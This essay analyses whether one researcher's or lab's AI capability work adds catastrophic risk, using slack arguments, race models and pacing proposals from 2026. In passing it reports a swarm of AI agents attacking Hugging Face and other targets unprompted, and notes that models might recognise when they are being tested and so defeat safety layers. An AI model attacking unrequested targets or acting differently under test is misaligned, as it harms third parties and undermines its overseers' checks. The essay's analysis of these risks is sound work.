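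Isaacs and colleagues also discuss a case by the philosopher Andrew Chignell, in which a restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million chicken sandwiches. Sales have stayed within those limits every month for ten years. Even so, they calculate that buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches causes more than 0.08 extra chickens. To get the effect below 0.001, a customer would have to be over 99% confident that the month's sales will use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens, inside the limits of 995,000 and 1,000,000.

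A shop worker who knows the shop's sales and ordering policy might have information that good. Slack would also absorb a single purchase if a government bought and destroyed whatever farmers couldn't sell, since even millions of purchases might then make no difference. McMullen and Halteman say such price supports were once common in farming, but governments have largely abandoned them over the past twenty years.

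Hedden identifies another exception, in which a buyer knows neither the level of sales nor the threshold but knows that someone keeps them apart. If Richard always sets his print run so that sales won't come near the threshold, his customers can rely on the gap without knowing either number. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls world output.

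### What could be slack in AI

The most obvious candidate for this slack is a safety margin, the gap between today's models and the level at which they could cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

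Capability research uses up a margin of that sort. A new training method doesn't fall apart at the end of the month as Richard's shirts do, so it is more like the chicken left in stock. A contribution made well inside the margin does no harm at the time, but it makes the margin run out sooner. Slack would fully absorb it only if something restored the margin, for instance if safety researchers worked faster whenever capability research sped up. There is some sign that the margin is shrinking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, reports that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

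Developers also rely on layers of safeguards, so that a failure in one need not cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring of how staff use the models, isolated environments for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and security for the files that contain a model. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), stacking redundant safety techniques could cut the probability of failure to one in ten billion if the techniques fail independently. Five independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 100,000 cases. A 1% chance of a shared weakness that defeats all five would raise that risk to about 1%, a thousand times higher. A model's ability to tell when developers are testing it might be such a weakness.

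Layers make every contribution less dangerous, but the latest one can still be more dangerous than the average. Suppose that 1,000 equal contributions gradually raise each layer's chance of failure from zero to 10%. With five independent layers, the total risk grows with the fifth power of the number of contributions. The thousandth contribution then accounts for about 0.5% of the total, five times the average share of 0.1%. The total risk is only 1 in 100,000, so with eight billion lives at stake, that contribution adds about 400 expected deaths. But a second thousand contributions would multiply the total risk by 32.

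The remaining candidate for slack is society's capacity to repair harm. Suppose emergency teams can clean up after ten serious AI-assisted break-ins a month, and six occur on average. One more will usually leave no lasting damage. But if the break-ins occur independently, about 8% of months will have ten or more, and in those months the cleanup of an extra one is delayed while its damage spreads. The slack also disappears if the average rises to ten and stays there.

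Repair can absorb smaller harms that might otherwise build up to a catastrophe, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it can't undo the catastrophe itself, which is irreversible by definition. Anthropic likewise assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes creating slack on purpose, much as regulators require banks to hold capital against losses. Each model would get a score equal to its effective training compute times its autonomy times its reach, with autonomy and reach rated from 0 to 1 relative to the rest of the industry. A model rated 0.5 on both would score a quarter of its compute. The required safety buffers would depend on the model's risk profile, and a coordinator would recalculate the score whenever the model's reach changed. Above a certain capability, even an isolated model would get a small score for reach. The system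 is only a proposal, but a working version would come close to Hedden's exception, because somebody would be responsible for maintaining the margin between models and danger.

### Whether developers know how much slack is left

A large margin gives a contributor little excuse if nobody can measure it well. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 contributions, the best guess puts a single dangerous threshold 200 contributions ahead, and that crossing it raises the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the effect of the latest contribution depends heavily on the standard deviation:

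| Standard deviation of the estimate | Effect of one contribution (percentage points) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 contributions | 0.00003 | 2,100 |
| 100 contributions | 0.005 | 430,000 |
| 200 contributions | 0.012 | 970,000 |

Regulators in some industries state how much risk they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. But AI developers mostly use capability thresholds without attaching a probability of disaster to them.

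A developer can stay below its own threshold without knowing how close it is to danger. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that thresholds also differ so much between companies that outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed one.

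Measurement is a further problem. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

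In the same post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Budolfson's argument requires slack that people know will be there, but this safeguard had a gap that Anthropic didn't notice for months. Anthropic also lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

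All this evidence comes from one company that discloses a lot, so it doesn't prove that no developer could measure its margin. But it makes claiming a standard deviation of 50 contributions rather than 200 hard to justify, and even harder for an individual researcher, who sees less of the evidence than the company does.

### Where the comparison with chickens breaks down

Chicken production visibly responds to demand. American producers hatched 8.32 billion broiler eggs in 1997 and 9.62 billion in 2017, as both the population and chicken consumption per person grew. When restaurant sales collapsed early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one processor was destroying 750,000 unhatched eggs a week. Isaacs and colleagues base their figure of 0.76 on such evidence, and both of their arguments start from it.

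There is no such figure for AI, because no amount of AI research has yet caused a catastrophe. Their reasoning therefore supports only a conditional conclusion about AI. If the whole field adds 10 percentage points of risk, a contributor who can't locate the threshold adds roughly a thousandth of that. Someone who thinks the field adds no risk can reject the premise, but their excuse then relies on AI being safe rather than on slack.

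The carrier pigeon example also loses its force as a reply to Budolfson. Observation shows that most of the signal gets through in farming, but no observation rules out that laws and safeguards stop 99% of what would otherwise lead to AI catastrophe. If they did, one contributor's effect would be a hundredth of what it seemed, and so would the effect of the entire field.

Parity is also less secure for AI. Isaacs and colleagues argue that the chicken market is more like a million independent shops than one giant shop, so distant purchases hardly affect what a local purchase does. A handful of frontier labs is closer to the giant shop. If one of them is about to start a large training run, contributions just before it may matter much more than those just after. An engineer may also know that a particular project is about to end, much as the shop employee knows the ordering policy. That engineer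 could be correct in claiming to make no difference.

Competitive pressure probably does carry over from the broiler market to AI. McMullen and Halteman argue that competition forces firms to keep waste as small as is financially possible, since a producer who regularly sold broilers as dog food would go out of business. A safety margin is also expensive for the company that keeps it, because it means holding back or delaying a stronger model. Competing labs therefore have a reason to shrink their margins, and a contributor who relies on those margins is assuming that labs will resist the pressure.

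### Slack that absorbs everyone

*Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) describes what it calls the chunky fallacy, which is to claim that a system is sensitive to large changes but not to small ones, even though enough small changes make a large one. Another mistake is to generalise from the first step in a series when later steps have different effects. Both mistakes are easy to make when a system has slack, because the first few contributions may really do nothing.

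The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's further reply to Budolfson compares the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to exhaust the slack with the number willing to do so. If too few are willing, the slack absorbs all of their acts together, so the group achieves no more than each member does alone. If enough are willing, none of them has good reason to be so confident that the slack won't run out.

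Suppose a lab has 200 equally productive researchers but only enough chips to test the ideas of 150. The first 50 departures wouldn't reduce its output, but each later one would remove a full researcher's work. If only 30 people would ever leave over safety, all 30 could go without slowing the lab down. The objection that judging each departure separately makes a useful joint protest look pointless doesn't apply here, because the joint protest would be useless too.

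Now suppose that 100 people are willing to leave, and that each thinks any number of the other 99, from none to all, is equally likely to leave. When one person leaves, the lab loses a full researcher's work if at least 50 others leave too. The chance of that is 50%, so the expected loss is half a researcher's work. This is also the average loss per person if all 100 left, since the lab would then lose the work of 50 researchers.

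Chappell's reply is weaker when people know what the others will do. A researcher who learns that exactly ten colleagues are leaving can be sure that the lab has enough slack to absorb an eleventh departure without slowing down, even if 89 others would have been willing to go.

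## How rivals respond when one lab slows down or speeds up

Even if a departure slows one lab down, the frontier may advance almost as fast, because other labs are building much the same thing. In some economic models of such races, rivals cancel out one lab's restraint, while in others they add to it. The results differ mainly because of what the models assume about how the labs' efforts combine into one risk and what a lab gains by being ahead.

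### The most capable lab or every lab

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. As in Carlsmith's model, development is safe up to a threshold that rises with safety progress. Here the threshold rises at a constant rate, more slowly than a firm advancing at full speed. Once the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate that can grow with the distance between that firm's capability and the threshold. The weaker firm's capability does not affect the hazard.

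On this assumption, a follower's research adds no direct risk until the follower overtakes the leader, and a leader's pause helps only until the runner-up reaches the same level. If the leader is six months ahead of a follower moving at full speed and stops for good, the frontier stands still for six months until the follower catches up and starts advancing it. Even a permanent stop therefore delays the frontier by only six months. A lab that is exactly level with a rival changes nothing by stopping unless the rival responds. There may also be danger during the six months, because the leader's existing models may already be above the threshold and would remain dangerous until safety catches up.

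Gan instead adds the labs together. Each lab trains and runs its own models, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys them all. With three labs:

industry hazard = [H(x₁) + H(x₂) + H(x₃)] ÷ 3

Here H(x) is the cumulative hazard if all three labs put a share x of their computing power into capability research. Every lab's research counts toward this hazard, whether or not the lab is leading.

In Gan's scenario, three equally capable labs together carry a 75% probability of catastrophe. Suppose one is removed and the other two carry on as before. If the labs' hazards add up, the cumulative hazard falls by a third, from 1.39 to 0.92, and the risk falls to 60%. If only the most capable lab matters, the risk stays at 75%.

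Adding up the labs' risks suits accidents, since each lab's training runs can go wrong in their own way. Counting only the leader suits dangers that arise as soon as anyone has a sufficiently capable system, for example because governments aren't ready for what it can do. Reality could lie in between. If labs use similar methods and overlook the same flaws, their models will tend to fail together, and a third lab will add less than a third of the danger. Gan points out that the formula is meant to isolate the labs' incentives and does not estimate how much danger an additional lab brings.

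### One lab in three nearly stops

In Gan's scenario, each lab starts with 50% of its computing power devoted to capability research. The labs race because speeding up endangers every lab's business, but each lab counts only the danger to its own, and because speeding up improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A year's head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. A racing lab would therefore accept another month of delay only if the month cut cumulative hazard by 0.083, 33 times the cut the three labs would require if they decided jointly.

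Now suppose one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level that would maximize the three labs' combined profits. Its rivals choose again, and each settles at 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule held all three labs to 0.06%, the probability would fall to 6%, so one lab's cut alone achieves 27% of the reduction the rule would bring.

The lab's own restraint removes 14 percentage points of risk. The rivals' response removes another 4, reinforcing the restraint, so the offset is negative. The precise risk under the common rule is 5.8%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.06. If the two rivals had stayed at 50%, the industry's hazard would have been two thirds of 1.39 plus one third of 0.06, or 0.94, which gives a probability of about 61%.

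The size of the offset depends on whether it is measured in research effort or cumulative hazard. The first lab cuts its research share by about 50 points and the two rivals cut theirs by a combined 30, so the offset in research effort is minus 60%. In cumulative hazard, it is only about minus 25%. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, cutting research share from 50% to 35% delays a lab by only about two months, because its stock of chips keeps doubling every six months and makes up for much of the lost share.

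| One lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if rivals had stayed at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if all three labs did the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% |

Gan correctly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but that lab is only a third of the industry. Measured by the probability of catastrophe, its near-stop achieves 27% of what the rule achieves, which is not far below a third. Measured by cumulative hazard, it achieves about 41%, which is more than the lab's share. The probability figure is lower because the other two labs are still racing, and probability saturates when the hazard stays high. The scenario therefore gives little support to a lab that calls its own restraint pointless.

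These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan assumed that labs would race at 50% and then set the strength of competition to produce that result. If the race lasted less than about 13 months instead of 18, no strength of competition would produce it. In the scenario, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period and ignores its income from customers, whereas real labs can change course when a rival releases a new model.

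### When restraint makes rivals speed up

The rivals in the scenario respond to a very large change. A small one can have the opposite effect. When one lab eases off, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, which has two consequences. An extra push now moves the rival's odds further, because a head start matters most to a lab whose chance of winning is close to 50%. But the rival also has more to lose from a catastrophe. Gan derives the balance between the two for N labs that start level:

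rivals slow down if Π/B > N(N − 2), and speed up if Π/B < N(N − 2)

In this model, if there are two labs and one slows down, the other does too, whatever the prize is worth. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab's business is worth without it. That threshold rises to eight times with four labs and fifteen times with five.

Gan's scenario has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times each business, which puts it on the boundary where rivals don't respond to a very small change in a lab's speed. One researcher's departure changes a lab's speed only slightly, so in the scenario rivals would neither offset the effect nor add to it. With four labs and the same prize, the formula implies that rivals would offset part of the effect if they had room to speed up. With Gan's other numbers they would have no room, because the four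 labs would already be putting 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows.

Rivals can also undo part of the benefit of safety work by racing faster. Suppose safety research across the industry becomes 25% more productive. At the old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs find speed less dangerous, so they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. In the cases Gan calculates, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Labs also race faster if they all raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%. They then raise capability research to 75% by using computing power that had served customers, and the risk falls to 54%. Safety work still helps a great deal in this scenario, but assuming a fixed pace of research would overstate its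 benefit.

If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would move all of them forward together. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This result depends on complete and immediate publication, because a lab that published late would keep a head start. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, which would have access to the published findings too.

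### Racing, pacing or either

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other at any time. As a result, and unlike in Gan's model, two patterns of behaviour can each sustain themselves under the same conditions. In the first, both firms race forever. In the second, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a leader close to the safety threshold holds back while the follower catches up at full speed, and then both advance only as fast as safety does.

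The possible patterns depend on how the hazard compares with the profit from speed. A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. Safety advances at speed g, where full speed is 1. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value to a firm as it actually has. The middle column of the table shows an example in which a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 2% and lowers its rival's by 1%, while safety advances at half of full speed.

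| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5% a month | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5% to 1% a month | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1% a month | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing. If they race, each gains an extra half-month of progress every month. A firm's own extra progress raises its profit by 1% and its rival's lowers it by 0.5%, a net gain of 0.5% a month. A firm that cares only about profit won't give that up to avoid a hazard below 0.5% a month. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's progress does the same damage either way, so the leader gains the full 1% a month by racing and will hold back only if the hazard is higher than that.

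In the middle region, the effect of a slowdown depends on what the rival does after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh calculate a case in which the leader starts on the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the pace of safety until the rival draws level, and both then race, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. But if the rival is willing to keep to that pace once the firms are level, the same slowdown keeps both firms safe permanently. The two cases look the same from outside for the first few months, because the follower races to catch up in both.

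A lab in this region could therefore have far more influence than its share of the industry's research would suggest. Suppose continued racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and one lab's slowdown has a 5% chance of moving both firms from racing to pacing at the threshold, where the risk is zero. Even if the slowdown has no effect in the other 95% of cases, it reduces the expected risk by half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths. The 5% is made up, and nobody has good evidence about the real figure.

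Some of the model's assumptions make pacing look harder than it might be. The firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that they would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Safety advances at a fixed rate without the firms' help, and faster progress would make pacing easier to sustain, mainly because a firm that paces would give up less growth. Other assumptions favour pacing. There are only two firms, each sees exactly how capable the other is, and stopping at the threshold removes all danger. Pacing also depends on where the firms start, since a leader already far above the threshold will keep racing rather than wait for safety to catch up.

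### Models that rivals can't see

Firms use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a model only after a fixed lag, when its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly breaks an understanding to keep pace with safety can then race for the whole lag before anyone responds. If safety advances at half of full speed, a ten-month lag lets the firm build a lead worth five months of full-speed progress. Its rival may start racing once it finds out, but it can't close the gap because both firms are then moving at full speed.

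How much secrecy matters depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, no understanding between the firms would hold even if each could see everything the other did. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag in detection, since a firm would rather hold back whatever its rival does. Between the two, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Suppose the firms in the earlier example discount future profits by 1.5% a month and the hazard is constant above the threshold. With a hazard of 0.55% a month, just above the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about ten months. With 0.75% a month, the maximum is more than five years. Hiding models therefore threatens pacing most where the firms only slightly prefer it.

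Outside evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. This would help only if a rival believed the reports and could act on them in time. Firms may still race however short the lag is, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

### More competitors

Someone who starts a new lab, or helps a weak one catch up, may also change how hard the others race. In Gan's scenario, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk. With three labs, those figures rise to 50% and 75%, and with four or five, to 95% and 81%. Labs race harder because each new lab is one more rival to take the prize from, and because each existing lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates.

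Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the probability of disaster once someone reaches AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that stayed out of the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

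In this model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, which matches the response to a large cut in Gan's scenario. If the firm could quietly speed up again, its rivals would have little reason to slow down. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. A contributor who strengthens one of a few leading labs might therefore do less harm than the lab's added speed suggests.

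Polborn (2025), in *Competitively irresponsible*, finds that adding players to a race makes them less reckless, and that the main danger comes from having at least two. In this model's equilibrium, all players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless one determines which levels can last. So a careful lab that becomes more careful does not change which levels are possible. Polborn's players choose how active to be, whereas those in the 2026 paper divide a limited budget between speed and safety, so a new competitor affects them differently.

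Gan shows that labs can become less reckless while the total risk rises. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, rather than sharing a fixed total, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, and labs may then do less research as more of them join. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause an accident.

### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

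One might expect a lab to slow down if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that its size may not matter at all. Two players are close to finishing AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy first. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything:

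payoff from deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff from letting the rival deploy = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player or its rival deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. A player deploys first whenever the probability that the system is safe times the value of the prize (πV) is greater than the cost of deployment (I), however large the loss from a catastrophe (D) is. Suppose the system is safe with probability 80%, deployment costs 1, the prize is worth 3 and the loss from a catastrophe is 20. Deploying first has an expected value of −2.6 and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −4, so the player deploys, even though both would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. With a loss of 100,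 it runs from 1.25 to 26.25.

The conclusion depends on what happens if a player waits. Tan's comparison assumes that the rival deploys at the same time with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not reduce the risk. If waiting instead gives the rival time for more safety work, the chance of a safe system might rise from 80% to 85%. In that case, if a catastrophe means a loss of 20, waiting is worth −3 and the player still deploys. If the loss is 100, waiting is worth −15 and deploying is worth −18.6, so the player waits. When waiting lowers the risk by even a few percentage points, the decision again depends on the size of the catastrophe.

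The loser's share also matters. In the first example, the suicide region would disappear if the loser received at least 44% of the prize. AI companies share markets to some extent today, and customers can switch between them, so the winner-takes-all assumption fits a race for lasting military or political dominance better than it fits ordinary commercial competition.

Tan adds that players who think they are safer than their rival have a further reason to hurry. If a player gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70%, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 20, going first is worth an extra 2. In the example, this player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and a bigger catastrophe would make it more eager to go first. The argument is valid if the player really is safer and the rival really is about to deploy. But two labs can each believe they are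 the safer one, and at least one of them is then wrong.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about two states that share the same danger. Each state can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its work as safe as possible. Unlike waiting in Tan's model, pausing can reduce the risk, so a state may pause out of self-interest if losing control would harm it enough. If the harm would be very great, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it would be somewhat smaller, each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to do so. If it would be small, both race.

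A fourth outcome arises when one state has a clear lead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races, as critics of one-sided restraint fear. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. So does moderate uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires, because neither side can then be confident that racing would succeed.

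The critics often treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each side whatever the other does. They object that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, someone who speeds up a lab to stay ahead should count the rival's extra speed as a drawback.

### An experiment with falling behind

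Most of this theory has never been tested on real decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked them to play competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a bonus of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

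A winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The payoffs help explain why the higher risk made little difference. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, two players who always choose safe development can each expect 59 units. A player who chooses unsafe development just once against such an opponent wins by half a step and can expect about 99. But if both players always choose unsafe development, each can expect only about 7.

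The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's choice. In one of the regressions, the odds that a player would choose unsafely were 2.4 times as high when the opponent had done so in the previous round. If the probability would otherwise have been 50%, it would be about 70%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a round in which only one player had chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was reversed, and that player was somewhat more likely to choose it again when ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned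 these analyses in advance. They had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups and an influence of people's general attitude to risk, but found neither.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that rivals copy each other than that those who are behind take more risks. Copying would make the offset negative, since one player's caution would encourage the other's. Gan's condition also predicts this for a two-player race. But the participants risked only their own earnings, and a setback for the winner did not harm the loser. They never had to decide whether to hold back from a danger that a rival might cause anyway, which is the central decision in the other models.

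## Whether rivals replace what one lab holds back, and safety rules that assume they do

Cases where a lab held back an AI system are more direct evidence of whether rivals replace what is withheld than any theoretical model of an AI race. But there are only a few, and the older ones involved systems far too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### How quickly rivals catch up

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Six months later two recent university graduates released a copy that they had trained themselves, working largely from what OpenAI had published. OpenAI released the original in November. Withholding the model therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months, and might have delayed it longer if OpenAI had also kept its method secret.

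Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and Claude followed in March 2023. OpenAI was building the same kind of product regardless of Anthropic's restraint, which delayed the arrival of such chatbots by a few months at most.

Secrecy about methods doesn't stop rivals for long either. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the details of its training. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable scores, and published its method and the model's weights, the files needed to run it.

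Progress since then has also come in small steps. Withholding any one record-setting model between late 2024 and mid-2026, with everything else unchanged, would have lowered the top score on Epoch AI's index by at most about twelve weeks' worth of average progress.

These gaps measure how soon a rival followed, not how soon it would have succeeded alone. DeepSeek knew that reasoning models worked because OpenAI had demonstrated one. If DeepSeek would otherwise have needed until September 2025, OpenAI brought the technology forward by a year, although its lead lasted only four months. A short lead can mean either that rivals were about to make the same discovery, so the leader's work was replaceable, or that they copied it quickly, so the leader sped everyone up.

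Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast if one company didn't. In November he described a tension in Anthropic's strategy: a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". The two statements are compatible if the acceleration is small. But being ahead wouldn't accelerate the field if rivals fully replaced a leader's research, so Amodei doesn't think replacement is complete.

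Rivals also need chips to replace what one lab holds back. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei thinks China is several years behind the United States in its ability to produce frontier chips in quantity. If he is right, American labs could replace one another's work much more easily than Chinese labs could replace the work of all of them. A company that cites China as the reason it can't slow down alone would then be pointing to the competitors less able to replace its work.

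### Holding back a product or the research behind it

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause withholds a product, while the company's postponement of its next pre-training run delays research. Both steps are too recent to show whether rivals will replace what Anthropic is holding back.

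Rivals can replace a product quickly. A customer who can't buy the newest Claude can buy a competitor's model the same day, if it is good enough for the task. If a lab withholds a finished model for six months but a rival releases an equivalent after one, the public goes without that capability for one month.

Withholding a product may not slow research. A lab can keep using the withheld model to write code and run experiments for its successor, which then arrives on schedule. Withholding the model lowers the risk that outsiders will misuse it, but not the risks from training it and using it inside the company. It may even speed up a rival, which can buy chips with the money from customers who switch.

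Delaying a training run slows the lab's own research. It slows progress at the frontier more if the lab was leading and if its rivals would have learned much from the result. Rivals can't copy a model that doesn't exist, or read its published safety tests for hints about how it works. So research is harder to replace than a product, at least when other labs have been following the one that holds back.

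Anthropic now treats the deployment of dangerous models and the pace of research as separate policy questions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic said in its October roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models may need a further element covering the pace of research. Most existing safety rules cover only deployment.

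### The calls to pace the frontier

The argument over speed became public in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

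In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Delay also has value in Gan's model if the time is used this way.

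Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, whatever its rivals did. That step doesn't require it to slow down. The second step includes limits on speed. It requires the whole industry to take part, and it needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. This division fits the assumption that rivals will replace what one lab holds back. On that assumption, a company gains little safety by slowing down alone, but it can let evaluators in without falling behind.

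The first responses were friendly. Sam Altman said OpenAI would commit to one of the proposals, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). The day before, Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, had written that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race". It is easy for a rival to agree in public, so these statements are weak evidence that other labs would have slowed down.

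In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), an outside critic, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The leader would benefit from an agreed slowdown because it would keep its lead if every company slowed by the same amount. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would fail to reduce the risk.

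By November Anthropic had gone further on its own. Amodei announced the pause and outlined five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace frontier development. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

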